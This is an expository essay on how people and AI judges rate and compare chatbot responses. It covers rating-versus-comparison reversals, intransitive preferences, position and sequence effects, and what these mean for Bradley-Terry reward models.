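Bansal and colleagues collected short written explanations for judgements on 50 prompts. Three people explained each rating or comparison, and nobody did both kinds of task. In their abstract, they report that people rated denser responses higher but preferred accurate ones when comparing. Prominence predicts this if accuracy matters most to people, and evaluability predicts it if errors are hard to spot when a response is seen alone.

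The first example in their appendix shows the opposite, with the denser response winning the comparison and losing on ratings. The prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the word "peeling" and named two people once each. Response 1 was a short question about who peels oranges better. Response 2 was a longer story about two people sharing an orange, and it gave away the answer at the end. Neither contained a blank. Response 2 won the comparison by two votes to one, but its ratings were 2, 1 and 2, against 4, 4 and 5 for Response 1. Bansal and colleagues write that people chose Response 2 for its density.

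None of the annotators mentioned density. One who chose Response 2 found its question easier to answer, and another liked that it was a riddle and called the other response "kind of boring". The people who rated Response 2 listed its violations, such as breaking the word limit and repeating names. Evaluability can explain this after the fact. Anyone can check a word limit without a second response, but a dull response may seem duller beside a livelier one. Prominence explains it less well, unless annotators cared more about entertainment than about whether a response followed the instructions.

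The other two examples of conflict also differ from each other. In one, the prompt asked what *Age of Empires* is and supplied a long description of the video game series. Response 1 summarised the description, while Response 2 mostly copied it, and both stopped mid-sentence. All three people who compared them chose Response 2 because it had more information. Yet Response 2 was rated 2, 6 and 4, against 4, 6 and 5 for Response 1, and two raters complained that it copied the text or did nothing to summarise it. As with the dictionaries, the amount of content counted for more when people compared the responses side by side than when they rated each one.

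The remaining prompt asked for a question about how often something happens, without giving away the answer. One response got ratings of 7, 6 and 7 but lost the comparison by two votes to one, partly because an annotator thought it mentioned the answer. Nobody who rated it raised this problem. This fits the prediction that a comparison can reveal a fault, although the winning response also had high ratings (6, 7 and 5).

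Annotators can spot some errors without a comparison. One response to a question about Manchester United's record goalscorer named Wayne Rooney, and the other named a "Sir. Ralph Chapman". Three people rated the second response without seeing the first. All three gave it a 1, and two named Rooney as the right answer. So the prediction about hidden errors should apply only to mistakes that annotators don't already recognise and have no reason to look up.

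These are only a few examples, which the researchers picked as illustrations. The explanations may also differ from the reasons behind the main set of judgements, since most annotators didn't have to explain their choices. If people favour the most important quality partly because it is easy to defend, asking them to defend their choice could strengthen the effect.

If length is a fair substitute for density, the wider data support neither account of density. In the human comparisons, winning and losing responses both averaged 49.5 words and had almost the same number of distinct words. Responses rated 7 averaged 48.3 words, compared with 49.7 for those rated 3. Opposite effects on different prompts could cancel out in these averages, but there is no sign that either protocol favoured longer responses overall.

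### Ratings given side by side

Annotators comparing two responses see both and choose one, instead of seeing and scoring each separately. Researchers can separate the effect of seeing both from the effect of choosing by showing both responses but asking for scores. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Stephen Nowlis and Itamar Simonson in which everyone saw all the products together, but preferences still depended on whether people chose or rated. People who chose tended to prefer cheaper products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave. People who rated how likely they were to buy each product preferred better brands, such as a $179 Panasonic.

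Bansal and colleagues also tested whether seeing both responses changes how annotators rate them. Annotators rated each response in a pair from 1 to 7 while looking at both, and the researchers converted the scores into preferences. These preferences conflicted with those from separate ratings for 58% of 500 pairs. Separate ratings and direct comparisons conflicted for 59.4%, so changing only what annotators could see produced about as much conflict as also changing how they answered. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people attend to different qualities when they see both responses, as evaluability would predict.

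However, the result doesn't show that seeing both responses caused the conflict, because we don't know how often two rounds of separate ratings would have conflicted. The separate ratings tied for 40.8% of pairs. Suppose a second round had the same share of ties, independent of those in the first, and that the two rounds named the same winner in 75% of the pairs where both had one. The rounds would then conflict for 57% of pairs, even though annotators saw the same thing each time. Real ties might overlap more, which would reduce the conflict, but noisy ratings could easily produce a rate near 58%.

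The baseline is missing because nobody repeated the separate ratings. The researchers could have made a rough one from the existing data by splitting each response's four raters into two pairs and counting how often the pairs disagreed, though averages of two scores are noisier than averages of three. Recording which response was more accurate and which had the better style would also help, because a shift in weights should produce reversals in one direction, and a conflict rate doesn't show the direction of reversals.

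### AI judges and style

Most experiments with AI judges find that style has a larger effect on comparisons than on separate scores. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two responses an AI judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. The rewriting changed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two responses, but in only 9% when it scored them separately.

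They also rewrote some responses that broke formatting instructions to make them sound more assertive. Judges comparing these with responses that followed the instructions became much worse at picking the right one, while judges scoring them separately did about as well as before. Coarse scoring may explain part of this stability. The same judges gave identical scores to most equally good responses, and scores that rarely change will also miss small but real differences. The rewritten responses may also have benefited from being clearer, because a newer model rewrote answers from much weaker ones and could have improved their clarity as well as making them more assertive.

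*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that whether AI judges do better by scoring responses separately or by comparing them depends on the responses. One test used 319 pairs in which one response followed the instructions and the other looked polished but didn't. GPT-4o-mini picked the right response 78% of the time when it scored them separately and 68% when it compared them. For GPT-4o, the gap was only 88% to 86%. On ordinary responses, comparisons matched human preferences more often, by 67% to 62% for GPT-4o-mini and 69% to 52% for GPT-4o. The separate scores in this second test were plain ratings that could easily tie, which may explain some of their disadvantage.

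Jeong and colleagues also read the reasons a judge gave before choosing wrongly in 100 comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the bad response and then chose it anyway. If these reasons reflect how the judge decided, the judge detected the error but gave it too little weight. This differs from the hidden errors that evaluability predicts.

None of this is strong evidence about people. Neither study tested human annotators under both methods, and Jeong and colleagues link their results to psychology only by analogy, citing research on how people simplify complicated decisions. The polished responses were also built to exploit weaknesses in AI judges that people may not share. An AI judge may prefer confident prose because of its training, including training on human preferences, and this would not necessarily show how people divide their attention between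 two texts.

The results are the opposite of what evaluability predicts for people, which is that style should count for relatively less when they see both responses together. Researchers could test this prediction by giving human annotators Tripathi and colleagues' original and rewritten responses, and asking some to rate them separately and others to compare them. People would resemble the AI judges if an assertive tone helped more in the comparisons, or the students who preferred the polished lecturers if it helped more in the ratings.

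## How the other responses on offer affect a choice

Seeing a second response can change how an annotator judges the first, and seeing a third can change the choice between those two. A developer who splits a ranking of four responses into six comparisons therefore assumes that the annotator would prefer A to B whether or not C and D were there. The developer also assumes that the annotator's preferences form a consistent order. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no such order, and must contradict at least one of those preferences to complete the ranking.

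### When a third option changes the choice between two

Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, offered students either $6 or an elegant Cross pen, and 36% chose the pen. When other students could also choose an unattractive pen from a lesser-known brand, only 2% did, but 46% chose the Cross pen. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the better option it resembles. If every option had a fixed value, adding one could only reduce the shares of the others. In the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to larger sets, a new option reduces each existing option's share by the same proportion, so the Cross pen's share would have fallen to about 35%.

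Simonson and Tversky also demonstrated the compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often when it falls between two others. Students who chose between a $170 camera and a $240 camera split evenly. When a $470 camera was also available, 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Simonson and Tversky suggest that when people compare options, they give more weight to an option's disadvantages than to its advantages. The middle camera has only small disadvantages, while the other two each have a large one.

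Adding a middle option can draw far more choices from one extreme than from the other. Students split about evenly between a $40 cassette player and a $150 one, but when a $65 model was also available, 9% chose the cheapest and 43% the most expensive. Simonson and Tversky speculate that people find the lowest quality in a set of three especially hard to accept because quality is the purpose of a purchase. By analogy, adding a moderately accurate response to a set might mainly reduce how often people choose the least accurate one.

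The attraction effect may depend on how researchers describe the options. Many early experiments used bare numbers, such as the price and taste rating of an imaginary beer. Ratneshwar, Shocker and Stewart argued in 1987 that the effect arose because people couldn't evaluate such options meaningfully, and that it would shrink with more meaningful ones. Simonson and Tversky disagreed, and tested the effect with catalogue pictures and real samples. Adding a less attractive Panasonic microwave raised the share choosing a better Panasonic from 43% to 60%. But each group had only 60 students, so the margin of error on that 17-point rise is about 18 points. The test with real pens found a rise of 10 points, give or take 13. These experiments provide some evidence that the effect occurs with natural descriptions, but only weak evidence that it is large or reliable.

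Chatbot responses are closer to real products than to a table of numbers. To show an attraction effect, an annotator would have to notice that C is worse than A in every important way but not worse than B in every way. This is hard when the three texts differ in content, length and tone, but easier when C is nearly a copy of A with an obvious mistake, which can happen when a developer samples several responses from one model. A compromise effect seems more plausible for easily seen qualities such as length, since adding a very long response could make a long one look moderate.

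### How one person's choices can form a cycle

People can also make circular choices when they see only two options at a time, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such choices explained only about a tenth of the reversals between choosing and pricing in the gambling experiments, but a simple rule can lead people to choose in this way.

Suppose Ana cares most about accuracy but doesn't trust herself to judge small differences in it. If two responses differ by more than 1 point in accuracy, she picks the more accurate one. Otherwise she picks the clearer one.

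| Response | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 9 |
| Y | 7 | 7 |
| Z | 8 | 5 |

X and Y are close in accuracy, so Ana picks X for its clarity. She picks Y over Z for the same reason. But X and Z are 2 points apart in accuracy, so she picks Z over X. Fixed weights on accuracy and clarity could never produce this cycle, because they would give each response a single value. If Ana tries to find the best response by comparing two and then comparing the winner with the third, she will always choose the third.

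Tversky introduced an example like this one in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He noted that the rule is especially appealing when people can't measure the main quality precisely, and he designed five gambles to produce the same pattern.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
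| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky first tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose choices seemed to fit the rule. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in. The students saw each prize as a number but each chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in the chance easy to ignore.

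One student chose gamble a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%. Someone with a consistent order would then prefer a to e, but this student chose e over a 85% of the time. Another student said he took the higher prize when the chances of winning were close, and the better chance when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his preferences circular, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

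Six of the eight students had a cycle in their most frequent choices, and for five of them the pattern was too strong to explain as random error around a fixed order. Because Tversky had selected these students, the result doesn't show how common cycles are. Another experiment, with 36 new students, supports his explanation. With the original gambles, 13 of them met the criterion he had used to select the eight. When he doubled the gaps between the chances, which made them harder to ignore, only six did.

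### Changing preferences can look circular

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that such data don't prove that anyone has circular preferences. They imagine a student who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places. Over many weeks she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, so her order is A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. None of these orders is circular, but combining her choices across days produces a circular pattern.

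Annotators' preferences could change in the same way. Ana might want a quick answer one day, thorough advice the next and a friendly tone the day after.

Regenwetter and colleagues' test asks whether any mixture of consistent orders could have produced a person's choices. A single order can satisfy at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". The three frequencies therefore can't add up to more than 2:

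$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) + P(C \text{ over } A) \le 2$$

The advisor's frequencies add up to exactly 2, so she passes. A second advisor picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time. Those frequencies add up to 2.1, which no mixture of orders can produce. Observed frequencies can slightly exceed 2 by chance, so the statistical test checks whether the excess is larger than chance would explain, given the number of choices.

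For a loop of five gambles the limit is 4, because a single order can satisfy at most four of the five links. The choice frequencies for Tversky's student add up to 4.1. With 20 choices per pair, chance typically shifts this total by about 0.2, so preferences that change but are never circular could explain that loop. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and many other sets of choices by people and animals. They found violations only about as often as a test with a 5% error rate would report by mistake.

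According to Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, the test assumes that every choice is a new random draw from the person's mixture of preferences. If people instead keep one preference order for a whole session, their choices within that session are linked. Checking each session for a cycle would then be more informative than pooling the percentages.

Attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment have also led to different conclusions. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor report that early replications supported his findings, but later research raised doubts about the strength of the evidence. *Risky decision making* reports that recent studies did not reproduce his pattern. Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a violation of transitivity, because if a person's preference changes over time, their most frequent choices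 can form a cycle even if their preference is never circular at any one time.

A reward model that uses the Bradley-Terry formula can't fit a lasting cycle, whether the person follows a rule like Ana's or changes their mind like the advisor. Even if people's preferences are consistent at each moment, as Regenwetter and colleagues argue, no single fixed reward fits choices that cycle.

### Cycles from pooling different people

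In the earlier example of pooled rankings, Ana, Ben and a third annotator held the same three orders as the advisor, so together they produced the same cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving ties aside, a single reward can match the majority on every pair only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. With a cycle, A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. When each majority is two thirds, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are all equal, so the reward model predicts an even split for every pair instead of a two-to-one majority.

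The same calculation applies to one person whose choices form a cycle, but the remedies differ. A developer could fit a separate reward to each of the three annotators, or to groups with similar tastes. That wouldn't help with a cycle in one person's choices. For that, the developer would need a model that predicts the result of each comparison directly, without first scoring each response.

Liu and colleagues estimate that cycles arise in about 6% of the possible mixtures of orders over three responses. They also prove that under two standard models of how people rank things, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. The second result is less damaging than it sounds, because in both models the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The cycles appear because the majority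 in a limited group of annotators can differ by chance from the majority in the wider population, especially when responses are almost equally good. A large, stable cycle like the one among the three annotators would be a more serious problem.

### Evidence of cycles in judgements of responses

Several researchers have built reward models that can represent cycles, but some of the cycles they test on are artificial. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, 2025) give each response several numbers instead of one. They made their test data from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI ratings of responses on four criteria. In one cycle, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on truthfulness, and C beats A on helpfulness. No judge had said that A was better than B overall, so the cycle comes from changing the criterion for each pair.

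On four such datasets, a Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 50% to 63% of the verdicts correctly, and the new model predicted all of them. No single reward could have scored above 67%, because it must get at least one verdict wrong in every three-way cycle. The experiment shows that the new model can learn cycles, but not that annotators produce them. Zhang and colleagues also describe two cycles that they say arise under unchanged criteria, but they attribute the preferences in each cycle to different evaluators, so the cycles would come from pooling different people's judgements.

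Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built their cycles in the same way in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, and in some cases added a fourth response that beats the other three. They also tested reward models on RewardBench 2, an ordinary benchmark. With the larger of their two base models, the Bradley-Terry version and Zhang and colleagues' version both scored 70.1%, and Huang and colleagues' own design, which combines the two, scored 71.0%. The ability to represent cycles made little difference here, but RewardBench 2 may contain few cycles because most of it involves picking the best of four responses.

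AI judges do produce cycles when the question stays the same. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o compare every pair among ten responses to each problem. Its verdicts contained at least one cycle for 64% of programming problems and 38% of mathematics problems. But a single cycle could easily come from a few close calls, such as those between equally correct programs. Purely random verdicts would produce about 30 cycles per problem, among the 120 possible groups of three responses.

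None of these results shows a stable cycle in one person's judgements of responses. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both cite Tversky's 1969 paper as evidence that human preferences can be circular, but his evidence comes from students choosing between gambles and between college applicants. To test this with chatbot responses, a researcher would need one annotator to judge every pair from a set of three responses many times. Tversky could repeat pairs because his gambles looked so alike that the students weren't sure whether any pair had come up twice. Annotators would soon recognise responses they had already read, and might repeat their earlier answers.

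## How order changes judgements

People can change their choice when the same options appear in a different order. In a position effect, the verdict depends on where a response appears within its pair. In a sequence effect, it depends on the items the annotator judged earlier in the session. Sequence effects are probably stronger for ratings than for comparisons, because an annotator comparing two responses always has one as a standard for the other.

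### Why first or last place can help

Researchers asked shoppers to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. According to the article *Choice Blindness*, 40% chose the pair on the far right, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Shoppers preferred it to the pair on the far left by about four to one, and *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* reports that nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued from evidence like this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to their own higher mental processes.

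In the Bradley-Terry formula, odds of four to one correspond to a reward difference of ln 4, or about 1.39. If the later of two chatbot responses had an advantage that large, it would beat an earlier response whose reward was higher by 1 about 60% of the time. The real effect for chatbot responses is probably smaller, because the stockings were identical and shoppers had nothing else to go on.

Either the first or the second response could plausibly have an advantage. An annotator may read the first response more attentively and use it as the standard for the second. If Ana reads the correct explanation of stale bread first, she may notice that the friendly response contradicts it. If she reads the friendly one first, she may accept its mistake and then find the correct one curt. But the second response is fresher in her memory when she decides. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and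 Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, note that people remember the earliest and latest items in a series best, and tend to grade items they remember well more favourably. Memory should matter less when both responses stay on the screen.

People choosing among identical objects don't always favour the same position. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* (Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani) describes reports of people preferring the middle item as well as reports of people preferring the one on the right. So we need to measure how annotators choose between chatbot responses to know which position they favour, if any.

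### Measurements on model responses

In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that NVIDIA's annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. With roughly 9,100 pairs, the margin of error on this 5.1-point gap is about 2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers suggest two other explanations. Stronger models may have supplied the second response more often, or the response that annotators read last may have made a stronger impression. The second response also received the higher helpfulness rating more often, in 39.3% of pairs compared with 33.9% for the first. Annotators gave these ratings before choosing, so a habit that affects only choices can't explain this difference. Stronger models could explain the gaps in both choices and ratings, as could a tendency to rate the later response more generously.

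The strength of the preferences is slight evidence for a position effect. "Slightly better" verdicts favoured the second response by 18.5% to 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 points of the 5.1-point lean. Stronger preferences were almost evenly split, at 23.1% to 21.7%. If the lean arose because better models more often produced the second response, it should also have appeared among these stronger preferences. Researchers would have to show the same pairs in the opposite order to settle the question.

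*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. Across the 21,690 comparisons, each model supplied response A as often as response B, so stronger models couldn't skew the verdicts towards one position. Annotators showed no particular preference for either position. For 10% of the pairs, the researchers added a copy with the responses swapped. On average, over 90% of the verdicts stayed the same, and the researchers concluded that position bias was very low.

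That rate may make individual annotators look more consistent than they were, because each verdict was the majority vote of three people. Suppose each person picks the better response 86% of the time, ignoring ties. A majority of three then picks it 95% of the time. Two majority verdicts on the same pair would match 90% of the time, but two verdicts from one person would match only 76% of the time. Many pairs were probably also easy to judge, because the models ranged from GPT-4o to small ones that performed poorly in these languages.

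### What swapped pairs can show

A verdict can change after a swap because of position or because of random error. To separate the two, write d for the reward difference between A and B, and b for the advantage of being shown first. Then

$$P(A \text{ wins when first}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(d+b))} \qquad P(A \text{ wins when second}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(d-b))}$$

The next table shows what happens when someone judges a pair once in each order, without remembering their first verdict.

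| Reward difference d | Advantage of first place b | Picks the first response both times | Picks the second response both times | Total that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 39% | 14% | 53% |
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 11% | 42% |
| 3 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 7% | 3% | 10% |

The position effect hardly changes the total. For a reward difference of 1, an advantage of 0.5 raises the share of changed verdicts by only 3 points, since most of those verdicts would have changed anyway. The effect appears in the gap between the two middle columns. If ties aren't allowed, this gap always equals the percentage points a response gains by moving from second place to first. Here A wins 82% of the time in first place and 62% in second, a gain of 20 points.

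Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test with people in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They divided 75 crowd workers into groups of three and gave each group 15 pairs of responses to one question, with every pair shown in both orders. The workers had to pick a winner from each pair. The instructions told them to open response A before response B, so the position on the screen matched the reading order.

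The paper reports an order bias of 0.20 for people. This appears to be the larger of two rates, how often people picked the first response both times and how often they picked the second both times. Random choices would give about 25% for each, so 0.20 isn't evidence of a position effect. The other rate could be anything up to 20%, so people changed their verdicts on between 20% and 40% of pairs, and position changed a response's chance of being chosen by between 0 and 20 percentage points. If both rates were 20%, the result would match the table row with a reward difference of 1 and no position effect.

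Koo and colleagues report both rates for AI judges, which makes those results easier to interpret. GPT-4 picked whichever response came first in both orders for 17% of pairs, and whichever came second for 6%. Both rates are below the random baseline, but GPT-4 still favoured the first position by 11 percentage points. For Vicuna, a much weaker model, the rates were 32% and 17%, a gap of 15 points. Vicuna was far less consistent than GPT-4, changing its verdict on 49% of pairs compared with 23%, but only slightly more biased towards the first position.

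Order can have a large effect on close pairs even when its average effect is small. In the NVIDIA data, the second response won 53.3% of the pairs that had a winner. Suppose position caused all of the excess over 50%, and mattered only for the fifth of pairs in which the responses were almost equally good. The second response would then have won about two thirds of those pairs, and swapping the order would have shifted a two-to-one advantage from one response to the other.

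Opposite leans can also cancel out. If Ana picks the left-hand response whenever a pair is close and Ben picks the right-hand one, their pooled verdicts show no lean, even though position decides every close pair. It therefore helps to calculate the lean for each annotator separately. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues call their 5.1-point gap small compared with the 25% to 75% that earlier research found for AI judges. But the earlier figures come from swapping the order of the responses in each pair and checking individual verdicts, so they don't measure an average lean.

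Researchers can also repeat some pairs without swapping them, to measure how often verdicts change through random error alone, but detecting an order effect this way takes a lot of data. With a reward difference of 1 and an advantage of 0.5 for the first response, verdicts match 62% of the time when the order stays the same and 58% when it changes. Researchers would need about 1,300 repeats of each kind for this difference to reach twice its standard error. If the order is random, they can use much less data by counting how often people choose the first response. People would choose it 60% of the time, compared with 50% if order had no effect, and about 100 judgements would be enough for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

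### How one item affects the next

The previous item can pull a judgement towards itself, which psychologists call assimilation, or push it away, which they call contrast. If Ana has just read an excellent response, assimilation makes her more generous to the next one and contrast makes her harsher. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found clear evidence of both in three sets of labels from crowd workers.

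Wang and Pananjady review several explanations of order effects. A person may look for similarities with the previous item, which produces assimilation, or for differences, which produces contrast. In a study of hiring, interviewers graded candidates more harshly after being generous to earlier ones. People also tend to expect a short series to be balanced, so after several verdicts of one kind they expect the other. This may explain why decisions by courts and loan reviewers tend to go against the preceding ones. For the same reason, an annotator who has chosen the left-hand response four times in a row might favour the right-hand one next. This sequence effect would look like a position effect.

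Yang, Zhang and Zhou (2012), in *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting*, looked for assimilation in about a million film ratings from the website MovieLens. After rating a film that averaged above 4.5 stars, people gave the next film 4.16 stars on average, compared with 2.72 after a film that averaged below 2. People tended to rate good films around the same time as other good films, which explains most of this gap without assimilation. Ratings were only 0.03 stars above the film's own average after a very good film, and 0.05 stars below it after a very bad one.

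The researchers also tested whether each person's high ratings tended to follow other high ratings, after adjusting for the averages of the film and the person. The correlation was positive for more than 70% of users, but for fewer than 50% when the researchers shuffled the order of their ratings. Assimilation could cause this, but so could rating similar films in a row. Someone who dislikes horror films and rates six of them in a row will score each one below its average, even if no score affects another. The average correlation was only about 0.08 higher than in the shuffled data, so any assimilation was weak.

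*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) includes an annotator's account of the opposite effect. Annotators rated how subjective 1,000 texts were on a scale from 0 to 100, and four months later two of them rated 250 of the texts again. In an interview afterwards, one of the two said that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next texts as more objective than they would have otherwise.

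This describes a contrast effect, but it is one person's impression, and Gailit and colleagues didn't measure the effect. The stockings study shows that people can fail to notice when order affects their judgement, and they may just as easily imagine an effect that isn't there. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, which the researchers suggest could explain some of the disagreement between annotators. The correlation between first and second scores was only 0.58 for one annotator and 0.42 for the other, partly because the researchers had picked mostly texts on which people disagreed strongly.

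### Learning the range

Order also matters because annotators don't know at the start how good or bad the responses will be. Range-frequency theory describes how people judge an item against a set they have already seen, but in a real session that set grows with every item.

Wang and Pananjady tested this with circles, whose correct order is obvious when they appear together. They told 240 crowd workers that five circles would appear one at a time, and asked them to rate each one's size relative to all five, using ten bands from the lowest 10% to the highest 10%. Workers earned a bonus for accuracy and couldn't go back to change an answer. Two workers saw each of the 120 possible orders.

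The scores spread out as the sequence went on. The two smallest circles got lower scores when they appeared later, and the largest got somewhat higher ones. Early on, workers stayed closer to the middle of the scale, presumably to leave room for more extreme circles. They had some expectations from the start, because larger circles got higher scores even when they appeared first. The shapes in the instructions or the size of the screen may have given them a rough standard.

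In another experiment, 50 workers each rated ten circles on a scale from 1 to 10. Half saw five small circles followed by five large ones, while the other half saw the same five large circles twice. The final five circles were the same for both groups, but they averaged 8.99 in the first group and 6.78 in the second. The second group had given the same circles an average of 7.94 the first time.

In a further experiment, some people's ratings contradicted their own comparisons. Fifty workers rated five circles, seeing the smallest first, then the three largest in increasing order, and finally the second smallest. The researchers then asked whether the first or last circle was larger. Half the workers correctly chose the last, but 16 of these 25 had not given it the higher score. When another 50 workers saw the same sequence with the first and last circles swapped, 49 gave the larger of the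 two the higher score. Earlier items alone can therefore lead someone to rate one option higher than another but judge it worse when comparing the two.

Wang and Pananjady propose a simple formula for this. If an item arrives in position t and ranks r-th among the items so far, counting up from the worst, its score is

$$y_t = \frac{r_t}{t+1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where the last term is random error. Without that error, the misleading sequence of circles gives these scores:

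| Position | True rank by size | Rank so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (smallest) | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 (largest) | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.33 |

The smallest circle ends up with a higher score than the second smallest. This can happen even when the judge is careful. Wang and Pananjady prove that if every order is equally likely, these scores are the best possible estimates of each item's final rank, as measured by squared error. The first item has to get 0.50 because there is nothing to compare it with.

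The formula also predicts that two items rated consecutively always get scores in the right order, apart from random error. That may be another reason ratings and comparisons matched so well in the NVIDIA data, where annotators scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other. If someone rates the responses far apart in a session, their standard has more time to change.

The researchers correct the scores by turning each one back into a rank. Their algorithm takes the items in the order they appeared, finds the rank whose predicted score is closest to the actual score, and inserts the item at that rank in a growing list. In the table, the first four scores put the circles in order of arrival. The last score, 0.33, is 2/6, so the algorithm correctly inserts that circle second from the bottom.

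Judges usually have some experience, so an extended version treats them as having already seen n₀ items and replaces t + 1 with n₀ + t + 1. The larger n₀ is, the less the algorithm changes the original ranking. With a suitable n₀, such as 5 or 10, it improved the rankings in the experiment with ten circles, and it also helped with the misleading sequence. But it made the rankings worse on the data from all 120 orders, where the orders were balanced and the original scores already ranked the circles well. It corrected too much there, especially when n₀ was small.

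Range learning should matter less in a long job. After 20 randomly chosen items, an estimate of where a middling response ranks is typically off by about 11 percentage points, and after 300 items, by about 3. Bansal and colleagues' annotators gave about 300 ratings each, so range learning would have mainly affected their early ratings. Wang and Pananjady similarly say that full-time essay graders see enough essays to develop a stable sense of the range. The problem could return whenever the mix of responses changes, for example when a developer starts collecting ratings for a much better model.

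### The order of questions and the layout of the screen

Annotators often answer several questions about the same text, and the order of the questions can also affect their answers. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, describe an earlier study in which people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The order had less effect on offensive language, which they found in 33.8% of tweets when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second. With both questions on one screen, the shares were 41.3% for hate speech and 40.0% for offensive language.

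Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts. All five groups judged the same 3,000 tweets after reading the same definitions, and three people in each group judged each tweet.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
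| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Because the annotators were assigned at random and the tweets were identical, these gaps are good evidence that layout changes judgements. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, possibly because it let people tick one box and move on, while separate screens made them answer each question. Having annotators judge all the tweets for hate speech first and then go through them again for offensive language produced 25% more hate speech labels than the single screen. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have affected the second pass, which would fit the lower share of offensive language labels in that layout.

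Chatbot annotators often score qualities such as correctness and coherence before they give an overall preference, as NVIDIA's did. If the earlier questions draw attention to errors, annotators could give accuracy more weight in their final choice. The hate speech experiments don't test this, but they make it more plausible that the form affects which response annotators prefer.

### What randomising the order does

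Random order prevents a position effect from consistently helping one model. In the earlier example, first place adds 0.5 and the true difference between A and B is 1. If the developer uses each order equally often, A wins 72% of the time, compared with 73% without a position effect, and the estimated difference in reward falls from 1 to 0.94. With a position effect as large as the one for the stockings, the estimate would fall to 0.66, which would still favour A but by too little.

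Even when software picks the order at random, a single verdict on a close pair depends partly on that order. Wang and Pananjady make the same point about competitions, where a random order is fair in advance but still favours some of the contestants on the day. Order also adds noise to ratings. Suppose random error in a rating has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the preceding items shift the rating up or down by half a point with equal probability. The total standard deviation rises to 1.12, and the developer needs 25% more ratings to estimate the average as precisely.

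Annotators score cautiously at the start of a job, before they have settled on a standard. Shuffling the items spreads these cautious scores evenly over all the responses, which pulls the averages of the best and worst responses slightly towards the middle. Shuffling also doesn't reduce the effect of a form's layout if everyone uses the same form.

Giving each annotator a different random order can also reduce agreement, because each one judges a given response after different items. A shared order would remove that source of disagreement, but all the annotators would then make the same error on the same response, and averaging their scores would not correct it.

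## Judging without a settled preference

Random error, scoring habits and order can all distort the judgements of someone who knows what they prefer. But an annotator may have no preference about two responses until someone asks for one. They may then work out a preference on the spot, or give an answer that reflects no opinion.

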